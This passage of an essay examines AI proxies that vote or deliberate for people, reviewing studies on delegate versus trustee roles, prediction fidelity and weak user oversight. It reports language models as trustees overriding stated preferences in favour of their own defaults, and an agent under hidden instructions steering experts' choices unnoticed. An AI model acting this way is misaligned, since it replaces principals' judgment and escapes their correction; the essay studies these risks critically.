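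Another part of the argument applies better to AI proxies. Mansbridge points out that negotiators need to say things in private that would embarrass them in front of their constituents, because they have to show the other side that they understand its position. A bargaining proxy also needs some discretion. If Ana tells it to oppose the playing field in all circumstances, it can never offer to support the field in exchange for votes for the roof. She would have to give it terms instead, such as the largest tax rise she would accept in return for the roof.

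### What happens when a model judges what is good for voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how a language model's votes change when it switches from delegate to trustee. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then each voted on behalf of every imaginary person. The topics included ten contested ones, such as abortion and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. The models voted on each topic in two opposite wordings.

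In the delegate role, the model used a person's biography to predict how they would vote. In the trustee role, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the person over different periods, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The researchers used five versions of the delegate prompt and six of the trustee prompt. They also asked each model, without any biography, whether it would support the proposal as good for society, and called this answer the model's default.

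On contested topics, trustees that gave most weight to the long term usually moved towards the default.

| Votes on contested topics | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
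| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. When the question was worded the opposite way, votes against reducing immigration also rose, from about 70 to about 88 percent. On the topics with an expert consensus, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, because trustees vote more like experts on settled questions but more like the model on open ones.

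But a trustee that merely drifted towards its model's default would look as if it were following the evidence, because the defaults already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases. A better test would use settled questions on which the model's default is wrong, and the study had only one such case.

It is also unclear how much of the drift is bias. The default prompt was about what was good for society, while the trustee prompts were about what was good for the voter. One imaginary voter, Margaret Thompson, is a Republican in poor health who supports a daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave the pension 85 points in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 for rejecting it. Margaret may well gain from the pension, but she may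 also want to live in a country where people provide for themselves, and the model's stated reasoning for its scores does not mention that wish. Some of the change among Republican and poorer profiles could therefore come from the model scoring people's benefits and ignoring their convictions. This explanation is plausible for pensions and healthcare but less so for immigration, where GPT-4o as a trustee voted for an increase on behalf of 98 percent of a very mixed group.

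As a trustee, GPT-4o mini gave contradictory votes, choosing to raise tariffs on behalf of 97 percent of the profiles and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was not capable enough to produce reliable scores.

Because the voters were fictional, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served them well. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The two larger models changed their votes more between roles than the two smaller ones, but a comparison of four models cannot show whether today's much more capable models would change theirs even more.

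### Who sets the weights?

Fulay and colleagues used two formulas to turn scores into votes. The simpler one is

U = α × short + (1 − α) × long,

where "short" and "long" are the scores for the short and long term, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the short term counts. The trustee works out U for a yes and for a no, and votes yes only if yes has the higher total.

Suppose Ana's proxy gives the playing field 30 points in the short term, because taxes will rise, and 80 in the long term, because the neighbourhood will be a better place to live. Rejecting the field gets 60 and 40. If the short-term weight α is 0.8, yes scores 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 and no scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, so the proxy votes no. If α is 0.2, yes scores 70 and no scores 44, so it votes yes. The totals are equal when 80 − 50α = 40 + 20α, which gives α = 4/7, or about 0.57.

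Ana and the playing field are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α decides her vote. If one company ran proxies for 600 residents with these scores, it could turn 600 no votes into yes votes by lowering α from 0.6 to 0.5.

In a similar case from the study, Claude, acting as a delegate, predicted that Maria, an imaginary Republican who looks after her elderly parents, would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, Claude gave healthcare 55 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and gave rejecting it 75 and 50. Her vote changes at α = 0.5. Margaret's does not change at any α, because the pension scored higher over both periods. So α matters only when the short and long term conflict, but the scores, which the model supplies, always matter. If Ana's proxy had given the field 70 points in the long term instead of 80, the turning point would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.5.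 Nobody can estimate a playing field's value to one resident over several decades that precisely.

The other formula divides the next 30 years into six five-year periods and adds up their scores, multiplying each by a higher power of α than the one before:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

Here a high α favours the long term, whereas in the simpler formula it favours the short term. If α is 1, all six periods count equally. If it is 0.5, the last period counts 1/32 as much as the first. A user who moved a slider marked "α" without knowing which formula it used could get the opposite of what she wanted.

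The proxy could let Ana set the weight on the long term herself, using a plainly labelled setting. But few people know how much weight they give the long term, and the right weight may differ between a roof and a playing field. The proxy could tell her that it will vote against the field if the weight is above 0.57 and for it if the weight is below, but then she might as well say whether she wants the field. A general setting saves her time only if she uses it for many items without checking each result, which means trusting the scores.

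### When the principal has no view

Delegates have a different weakness, which is that the person they represent may have no opinion on an issue. Suppose Ana has firm views on four of the ten items and has never thought about the others, which include a new contract for street lighting. An instructed proxy has no instructions on the lighting. A predicting proxy can still vote, but it has to predict what opinion she would form, and that may depend on whether she first talks to a neighbour who is afraid of the dark streets or to one who can't sleep because of the lamps.

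In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) describes the same difficulty for human representatives. Researchers expect representatives to respond to citizens' preferences, but they also find that those preferences depend on context. If so, there may be several correct ways to follow the instruction "vote as Ana would".

A trustee can always fill the gap, but with its own judgment, not Ana's. The results of Fulay and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as trustee may often vote the same way it would have if it knew nothing about her.

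People who do have a view may change it. Jacy Reese Anthis, Ken Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities. In one version, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. Participants gave their preferred budgets before and after, which differed by an average of 13.9 percentage points. When participants joined the discussion themselves, the difference was 15.4 points. Some of the change may be noise, since people asked twice rarely give identical numbers. But a delegate bound by the first answer would often have defended a budget its principal no longer quite wanted.

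Even a delegate with clear instructions has to decide how to argue for them. Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions given to AI agents in 5,947 budget discussions held on behalf of simulated people. Agents brought the final budget closer to their principals' wishes when those principals told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures. Exaggerated figures helped less than honest ones. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those built on Mistral Large had the least. So if two residents want the same thing and both have obedient proxies, one may still get more of it because she writes better instructions or uses a better model.

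The human participants liked forceful agents. Those whose agents were less cooperative more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves, and one participant complained that their agent "was steamrolled". If everyone responds by making their proxy less cooperative, the advantage disappears and the discussion gets worse. Limits on how much each agent may say would help, though Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested them.

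When Ana has no view on the lighting contract, her proxy can also leave the item blank or ask her. Leaving it blank lets the residents who do vote decide, but it does not attribute to her an opinion she never held. Asking her takes time, and the wording of the question can influence her answer. She might reply differently if the proxy mentions the price of the contract than if it mentions the number of dark streets. But she can ask for the other facts, and the opinion she forms will be her own.

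### Can people knowingly choose a trustee?

Supporters of trustees can reply that people often choose to rely on someone else's judgment. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate, and a saver lets a fund manager pick shares. If Ana knowingly tells her proxy to use its own judgment on the lighting contract, it seems disrespectful to insist that she study street lighting first.

This reply is strongest when the choice meets Mansbridge's conditions for selecting a representative. In one respect, an AI proxy could meet them better than a politician can. Before appointing it, Ana could have it vote on the last 100 items the town decided and compare its votes with her own opinions, a test no candidate for office can offer. But she learns little from the test if the company later changes the model. The test also covers only the proxy's record, so it might not reveal that a company with a stake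 in the lighting contract had trained the proxy to favour that company on that item alone.

It also matters what she chooses. If she appoints the library users' proxy, she sets the direction of her vote, even though she does not know how the proxy will vote on each item. If she appoints a proxy to do whatever is good for her, the direction depends on how the model defines a good life. A Republican who expected such a trustee to vote like a better-informed version of herself might be surprised, given how far the votes of the imaginary Republicans moved. Fulay and colleagues argue that users should know when a system departs from their expressed preferences. They also warn that if trustees became common, a few model providers could gain great power over decisions.

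There is only indirect evidence on whether people want AI trustees. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues also tried a process in which a single model interviewed them and then wrote the budget on its own, using their interview and four from simulated people. They rated it 6.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for having an agent argue on their behalf and 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves. Handing over the judgment was the least popular option, but the model was not a personal trustee because it weighed several people's views.

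The comparison with a surgeon is also limited because a patient's choice mostly affects the patient. If 600 residents knowingly appoint the same trustee, its judgment can decide every item for the 400 who did not. A political party can do this too when most voters support it. But a party has to defend a programme in public, where its opponents can attack it. A trustee that works out separately what is good for each of 600 residents has no programme to attack, and the other 400 may never learn why they lost.

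On a town budget, it therefore makes sense for a proxy to follow any instructions Ana has given and to ask her about important items they don't cover. It could use its own judgment on minor items that she would otherwise leave blank, if she has seen how it votes and can still overrule it before the count.

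## How accurately can a proxy predict what its principal would decide?

Ana won't write instructions for every item, so a proxy that follows her wishes will often have to guess them. How much she can rely on the proxy depends on its fidelity, or how closely its decisions match those she would have made. The delegate and trustee experiment could not measure fidelity because its voters were fictional. Other researchers have compared AI stand-ins with real people, with results that range from encouraging to poor, partly because the studies measured different things.

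### What a faithful stand-in has to copy

A proxy that only votes yes or no is faithful when it picks the answer its principal, Ana, would have picked. The standard is harder to state for a proxy that speaks, because Ana could make the same point in many different words. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a formal definition.

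Jarrett and colleagues describe a group decision as a series of T steps. At each step, the participants respond to a state x, such as the latest draft of a joint statement, with actions u, usually text. Their behaviour π gives the probability of each response in each state, π(u | x). A decision mechanism τ, such as a voting rule or a mediator, turns the state and the responses into the next state. The last state is the outcome. Let π* be the behaviour of the real people, and π̃ the behaviour of the group once AI representatives have replaced some or all of them. They compare three ways in which π* and π̃ could be equivalent.

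The strictest is cloning, which requires that

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every x and u.

Ana's clone would be exactly as likely as she is to write any given sentence, spelling mistakes included. She doesn't need such a close match if the mediator ignores spelling. Comparing responses one at a time understates how far an imperfect copy can diverge from her, because a small difference in one response can change the next draft, which changes the next response, and so on.

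The second kind of equivalence looks one step ahead. Let Q(x, u) be any score for making response u in state x, and define

B(π)Q(x, u) = E[Q(x′, u′)],

where x′ is the state that the mechanism produces next, u′ is the group's response to it, and E means the expected value, or the average over everything that might happen. The representatives are equivalent to the people if B(π̃)Q = B(π*)Q for every score and every mechanism under consideration. In other words, one more round is worth the same on average whoever responds. If every conceivable score and mechanism counts, only clones pass this test, since some scores depend on spelling.

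Jarrett and colleagues prefer the third kind, which looks only at the end of the process. It applies B once for each of the T steps, starting from a score for the final outcome:

B(π̃)ᵀQ = B(π*)ᵀQ.

Each B averages over one step, so the whole chain gives the expected value of the outcome. A representative can therefore pass this test with words quite different from Ana's, as long as the mechanism's outcomes have the same expected value. The paper proves that every clone passes the one-step test and that everything that passes the one-step test also passes this one. A representative can pass this test but fail the one-step test whenever some part of what people say, such as their style, never affects the value of the result.

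To grade imperfect representatives, the paper takes the difference between the two expected values under whichever mechanism and score make it largest:

Representativity = max L(E[Q(ω)] with the people, E[Q(ω)] with the representatives),

where ω is the outcome and L measures the difference. Despite the name, a lower number is better, and zero is perfect.

Whether a proxy passes as accurate can depend on how the outcomes are scored. Suppose Ana values a full-size playing field at 80, a half-size one at 50 and no field at 20. When she speaks for herself, the town builds the full-size field half the time and nothing otherwise, so her expected value is 50. A proxy that always secures the half-size field also gets her 50. By that score it represents her perfectly, even though the town never builds a half-size field when she speaks for herself. If the proxy has to match her expected value under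 every possible scoring, it fails, because each outcome would have to be as likely with the proxy as with her.

The definition depends only on outcomes, however broad the scores. If the town will approve the library roof by about 700 votes to 300 whatever Ana does, a proxy that votes against her wishes doesn't change the outcome, so it counts as a perfect representative for that vote. Tests on closer votes would reveal the error. But no test of this kind measures whether Ana authorized the proxy or can correct it. Jarrett and colleagues wanted representatives for simulations, in which researchers try out a procedure before using it on people, and do not advocate replacing accountable humans with them.

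### An experiment on finding consensus

The team tested representatives on data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion without seeing the others'. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, everyone wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the statement.

The AI representatives took over only the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues trained two versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, on the critiques of 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462, who had discussed different questions. Each representative saw its person's opinion on the question, the draft statement, and what the same person had written about other questions. Including the person's writing on other questions helped a lot in predicting the real critiques. Demographic details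 such as age, income and party did much worse on their own, and adding them to the person's writing improved the predictions almost not at all. A designer of Ana's proxy would therefore do better to collect things she has said than demographic details about her.

One participant, for example, supported a compulsory tax on great wealth but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The response from the larger trained model (30 billion parameters) agreed with the draft and included the same warning. The response from the smaller one (1 billion) only praised the draft for capturing the nuances.

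The researchers then had the mediator revise each statement using the artificial critiques. A separate model estimated how much the people whose critiques had been replaced would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell significantly with untrained representatives but little or not at all with trained ones, even when they replaced the whole group.

Another model judged the revised statements against those based on the real critiques. When the researchers replaced a single critique, the worst representative scored only 13 percentage points below the maximum, compared with 30 points when they replaced all of them. They suspect the gap was smaller because the mediator tends to give little weight to unusual critiques. A poor proxy can therefore score well because its principal's critique would have had little effect on the statement anyway. If Ana holds unusual views, a high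 score is weak evidence that her proxy represents her accurately.

The task was also easier than the one Ana's proxy would face under option (c), because each representative already had its person's opinion on the question under discussion and only had to predict that person's reaction to a draft. No participant read the revised statements to judge whether their representative had represented their views, though Jarrett and colleagues regard human endorsement as the firmest basis for judging fidelity.

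### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

In 2026, a Stanford class ran a test that was closer to Ana's case. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the class would later check their agents against these votes. The next week, each student talked to an AI agent about how they would vote and why, and the agent received a record of their answers. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. The class's instructor, writing with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, reports that the agents matched their students' earlier votes 62 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

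Two agents matched all ten votes. One student started with a paragraph on the issues she cared about, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that her agent kept returning to those issues and was learning nothing new. She asked it for ten rapid questions that would be hard for her, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions before asking his agent to interview him about his values and attack his answers so that he had to defend them. The agent occasionally summarized what it had learned, and he could respond.

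The test was too small to establish that hard questions and arguments make better proxies, though the instructor thinks they are probably a good approach. It produced 300 votes, and even if these were all independent, the margin of error would be about 5 or 6 points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the agents all voted on the same ten proposals.

The article puts the chance of two perfect scores by coin flipping at about 1 in 4,600, but for 30 agents it is closer to 1 in 2,450. Coin flipping is also the wrong comparison, because the agents did better than that on average. If every agent had a 62 percent chance of predicting each vote correctly, at least two of the 30 would predict all ten correctly about once in 38 tries. That is still unusual, so some agents were probably better than others, or some students were easier to predict. With only one student per method, it is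 impossible to tell whether the method made the difference.

Coin flips are also a weak baseline because an agent could beat them without knowing anything about its own student. If 70 percent of the students voted the same way on each proposal, an agent that always voted with the majority would have matched 70 percent of the votes, more than the agents that had interviewed the students. A better test would compare each agent with such a majority voter and with an agent trained on a different student.

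### Predicting a person and predicting a population

*synthetic respondents*, a set of online research notes, distinguishes predicting how a group will answer from predicting how a particular person will. A pollster needs only the group prediction, while Ana needs the individual one. A system can be accurate overall without being able to predict individual answers. If 900 of the town's 1,000 residents want to keep the library open, a system that answers yes for everybody is right for 90 percent of them and wrong for every resident who disagrees.

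The best-known favourable result on individuals comes from a project that built "digital twins" of more than 1,000 people by giving a language model transcripts of interviews with them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, reports that these twins reached a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is how often the twin gives the person's answer, divided by how often the person repeats that answer when asked again. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a relative accuracy of 85 percent means that the twin matches 68 percent of their answers (0.85 × 0.80). This is a fair way to grade the technology, since no twin can predict answers that people change for no reason, but it doesn't mean that Ana's proxy would get 85 of 100 votes right.

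Peng and colleagues' own results were much weaker. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and their humans was only 0.20, according to the notes in *synthetic respondents*. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean that the twins' answers carried no information about how people differ. If a yes-or-no question splits both the people and the twins evenly, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60 percent of the answers match, since (1 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.60. That is close to the Stanford result, although the questions were different.

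The two findings can both be right. A twin can score well on accuracy by predicting what most people think, but it scores well on correlation only if it predicts how people differ from one another. An interview may also give a model more information about a person than a questionnaire does. Still, the problem persists with newer models. In September, Gupta (2026) reported in the *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a new study found twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they model.

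*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report by Smith and colleagues (2026), found that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly. One might expect populations to be easier to predict than individuals, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out. The errors were especially bad for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that the artificial respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

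Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer, found errors of the following sizes in a system of AI agents called THESEUS. They come from Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

| What THESEUS estimated | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
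| Newer or less prominent questions | Up to 12.8 |
| All respondents together | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

THESEUS did best on questions that pollsters routinely ask. Nobody has polled Ana's town about its playing field, so proxies there would face the kind of question on which THESEUS did worst. Their one advantage would be that Ana could tell her proxy things about herself that no survey contains.

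The errors for each party are larger than the error for everyone together because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large one favour a measure, and a model estimates 65 and 35 percent, it is 15 points off for each group but exactly right about the total, 50 percent. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites the same pattern in the company's earlier work, where artificial samples came within four points of the overall result on familiar political questions, while errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

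Artificial samples did better on elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to big misses.) That gap is small, but Ana's proxy has to predict what Ana herself would decide, and a pollster can get a Senate race right without knowing how any particular person voted.

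### Why shared errors matter more than average accuracy

In the town's vote on the library roof, random errors left the result intact, but the same number of errors all favouring the losing side would have overturned it. It would take fewer one-sided errors to overturn a closer vote. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters favour a measure and 480 oppose it. If every proxy has a 10 percent chance of voting the wrong way, the measure loses about 52 votes, gains about 48 and still passes with about 516.

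Now suppose that the opponents' proxies never err, while 10 percent of the supporters' proxies still do. The measure gets 520 − 52 = 468 votes and fails, although 948 of the 1,000 proxies voted correctly. This system is 94.8 percent accurate, yet it gets the wrong result where the 90 percent accurate system got the right one. Even 20 errors among the supporters' proxies would defeat the measure by tying the vote at 500, and the system would then be 98 percent accurate.

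If s is the share of voters in favour and both sides' proxies have the same error rate e, the expected share of yes votes is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = 0.5 + (s − 0.5)(1 − 2e).

If proxies make errors at the same rate, e, for voters on both sides, the winning margin shrinks on average to 1 − 2e times its true size. As long as e is below one half, the expected winner stays the same, but in a small town chance can still reverse the result. With a 10 percent error rate, the measure fails about one time in 20. At 38 percent, the error rate of the Stanford agents, the expected result is 505 votes to 495, and the measure fails about four times in ten.

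Independent errors matter less as the number of voters grows. In a city of a million people with 52 percent in favour, even proxies as unreliable as the Stanford agents would almost never get the result wrong if their errors were independent and equally common on both sides. One-sided errors do not cancel out, however many people vote. If 10 percent of the supporters' proxies err and the opponents' never do, the measure gets only 46.8 percent of the vote and fails. When Verasight raised the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if the agents mostly shared their mistakes.

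Proxies that run on the same few models are likely to share mistakes, and running them again would not expose those mistakes. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat three times at weekly intervals, using three samples of real people and 21 artificial datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the artificial samples could become good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human results. So if Ana's proxy votes against the playing field in all 100 trial runs, she knows that it is consistent but not whether it votes as she would.

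If most proxies use one model, the town has a single source of error that residents may not notice. Human voters also share mistakes, for instance when a newspaper misreports the cost of a roof, but those mistakes come from many sources, and other newspapers can correct them.

In principle, if officials knew that 10 percent of supporters' proxies erred and no opponents' proxies did, they could correct the count by dividing the 468 votes by 0.9 to recover the true 520. To learn the error rates, they would have to ask a sample of residents how they would have voted, and repeat the survey whenever the model or the topic changed. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. The twins in the Pew study exaggerated differences between groups, while THESEUS pulled every group towards an even split. Also, if the measure passed with 468 votes because a statistician had adjusted the total, the town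 would have decided it by opinion poll instead of by counting ballots.

### When there is no settled view to match

All these measurements depend on the principal having an answer for the proxy to match. The students in the Stanford class found that they often didn't have one. "On many issues, we were not sure what we thought," *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports. The survey offered only yes and no, so a student's guess counted as much as a firm conviction.

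The class wanted each agent to vote as its student would after reading a proposal carefully. But it graded the agents against answers the students had given the week before, regardless of how carefully they had read the proposals. If a student changed his mind about a proposal while arguing with his agent, the agent would have lost a point for adopting his new view.

Fidelity becomes ambiguous even if nobody learns anything new, because a proxy that copies its principal's behaviour exactly can match her decisions less often than one that doesn't. Suppose that on any given day there is a 60 percent chance that Ana would say yes to the street-lighting contract. A proxy that always votes yes will match her 60 percent of the time, and no proxy can do better. A clone in Jarrett and colleagues' sense would vote yes 60 percent of the time, as she does, and would match her only 52 percent of the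 time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

If all 1,000 residents were as undecided as Ana, they would split roughly 600 to 400 when voting for themselves. The clones would produce about the same split, but the proxies that pick each person's likelier answer would vote yes unanimously. This may be one reason the artificial respondents in the Pew study made some opinions look nearly universal. Proxies designed to match as many individual answers as possible can represent the population as a whole less accurately.

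Accuracy is even harder to judge when the proxy helps form the view it then predicts. One Stanford student let his agent choose all the questions and, after ten, asked what it had assumed about him. It replied that he didn't want companies restricted, only transparent. He had never put it that way, but it struck him as exactly right. At other times, the class felt they were letting the AI think for them.

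The student agrees with the agent in both cases, so their agreement cannot show which case holds. One test would be to give some students a different principle that fits their answers equally well and see whether they found it just as convincing. If they did, the agent's votes would match their views mainly because the agent had suggested those views.

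## Do people supervise and correct their proxies?

Even a proxy that predicts Ana's votes well will sometimes vote differently than she would. Defenders of proxies can reply that the votes are still hers as long as she can inspect them, correct them and dismiss the proxy. This defense depends mainly on accountability, and it leaves open whether the power to correct a proxy matters if she never uses it.

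Ana's power to correct her proxy protects her even if she never uses it, provided she would hear about a bad vote in time and recognize it as bad. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people often do neither.

### Deliberating while the user is away

Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, offers the most direct evidence. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. An agent first interviews its user and saves what it considers worth keeping in a free-text memory. The user then sets how often the agent should look for new discussions. Each time, the agent reviews the open deliberations, joins those on which it thinks it knows the user well enough, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. The user may never hear about most of these deliberations. Users who care about a topic can instead send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first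 interviews them about that topic.

Each deliberation aims at a single consensus statement. Any agent can write a candidate statement if it thinks the existing ones miss an important position, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and chooses the one that beats every other, if one exists. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking, where it stays until the agent returns and moves it. So a user's ranking can change even if neither the user nor the agent does anything.

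Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A weekly email also shows each user the recent action by their agent that a language model judged most likely to misrepresent them. But the model checks actions against the agent's memory of the user, so it can miss a misrepresentation when that memory is wrong.

Few people used these powers. *Habermolt* reports that of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had ever revised one.

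The corrections that users did make had less effect than they might have expected. Editing the memory changes what the agent writes in future but not the opinions it has already written. Suppose Ana's agent joins five deliberations a week for a year, its memory wrongly says that she opposes all tax rises, and this affects one opinion in ten. She would have to find and correct 26 opinions by hand. The more someone relies on an agent, the more opinions they would have to correct. The platform also cannot distinguish a user who edits an opinion to fix the agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind. This matters because only a mistake is a reason to correct old opinions.

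### Does silence mean contentment?

Perhaps the users who changed nothing were content, since a good agent leaves little to correct. The platform's statements also weren't binding, so a user could reasonably ignore an opinion that didn't quite match their own. People might check more carefully if the agent were spending their taxes.

Still, more than a few of them probably had something to correct. The platform held 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent. If each opinion had only a 5 percent chance of misrepresenting its user, a user with 15 opinions would have a 54 percent chance of being misrepresented at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁵). About 49 of the 91 users would then have had something to correct, six times as many as ever corrected anything. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the true error rate and some agents probably wrote far more than others.

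The opinions were also suspiciously alike. The researchers measured how close in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

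Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to sit through an interview may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. But 36 people are unlikely to have chosen the same opening words independently, so the models probably supplied at least the framing. A user who finds nothing false in such an opinion may leave it unchanged, even if she would have raised a different point herself.

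The platform could ask users whether they feel well represented, but an experiment on professional analysts suggests their answers might not reveal much either.

### Can people tell which decisions were theirs?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people tend to assume experts who delegate work to an AI agent still make the important choices themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomized trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each specialist used an AI coding agent to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it.

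Before making their final recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices that each had two defensible answers (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and could weight every farm equally or give bigger producers more weight. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that answer, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

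Across the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time. The other 14 percent of choices went against the agent whichever side it took, so we can assume that about as many agreed with it only by coincidence. That leaves 86 − 14 = 72 percent of choices decided by the coin flip that set the agent's side. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed.

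Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting what they had chosen does not explain why so few mentioned it.

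The feeling of having made a decision is weak evidence of having made it. KIberblick reports that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the rest, and that none suspected anyone had set its position in advance. Ana could sincerely say that her proxy's votes feel like her own, even if a different model would have cast the opposite votes and she would have felt the same about those.

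However, people can adopt someone else's argument and still be the authors of their own opinion. If a neighbour persuades Ana that the town needs a playing field, the opinion is still hers even if she later forgets who told her. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. The agent also improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it.

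But the neighbour is one of many people Ana talks to, and she knows which side he is on. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and for 39 percent of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone who hears only one side's arguments, from an adviser she doesn't know favours that side, has had little chance to make up her own mind, even if all the arguments are sound.

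Voting on a budget differs from analysing farm data. The analysts were working on someone else's problem in an unfamiliar field, with synthetic data, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Ana knows her town, and she probably cares more about whether the school closes than they did about how to weight farms. I expect her to resist an agent's bias on the school, but perhaps not on the street-lighting contract, which she has no opinion about.

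A vote is also a single yes or no, and the agent had less direct influence on the equivalent choice in the trial, the final recommendation. Its lean on that choice shifted the analysts' answers by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But predictions based only on the leans on the four earlier choices were right for 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A proxy could likewise influence Ana's vote on the playing field without recommending how to vote, by reporting the cost per taxpayer instead of the cost per child.

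Expertise helps people supervise their proxies in some cases. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who did the same data-science assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. In the trial with the cooperative, by contrast, IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. This is probably because an expert can recognize an invalid solution, while both options in the trial were valid. Ana can check whether her proxy has mistaken the loan for the library roof for a grant, but checking won't show her that it leans toward one side, because there may be good reasons to vote either way.

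### Votes that members could take back

People have tried revocable delegation without AI in liquid democracy, where members of a group can vote directly or lend their vote to another member and take it back at any time. In 1884, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed a precursor in which elected candidates could pass votes to one another.

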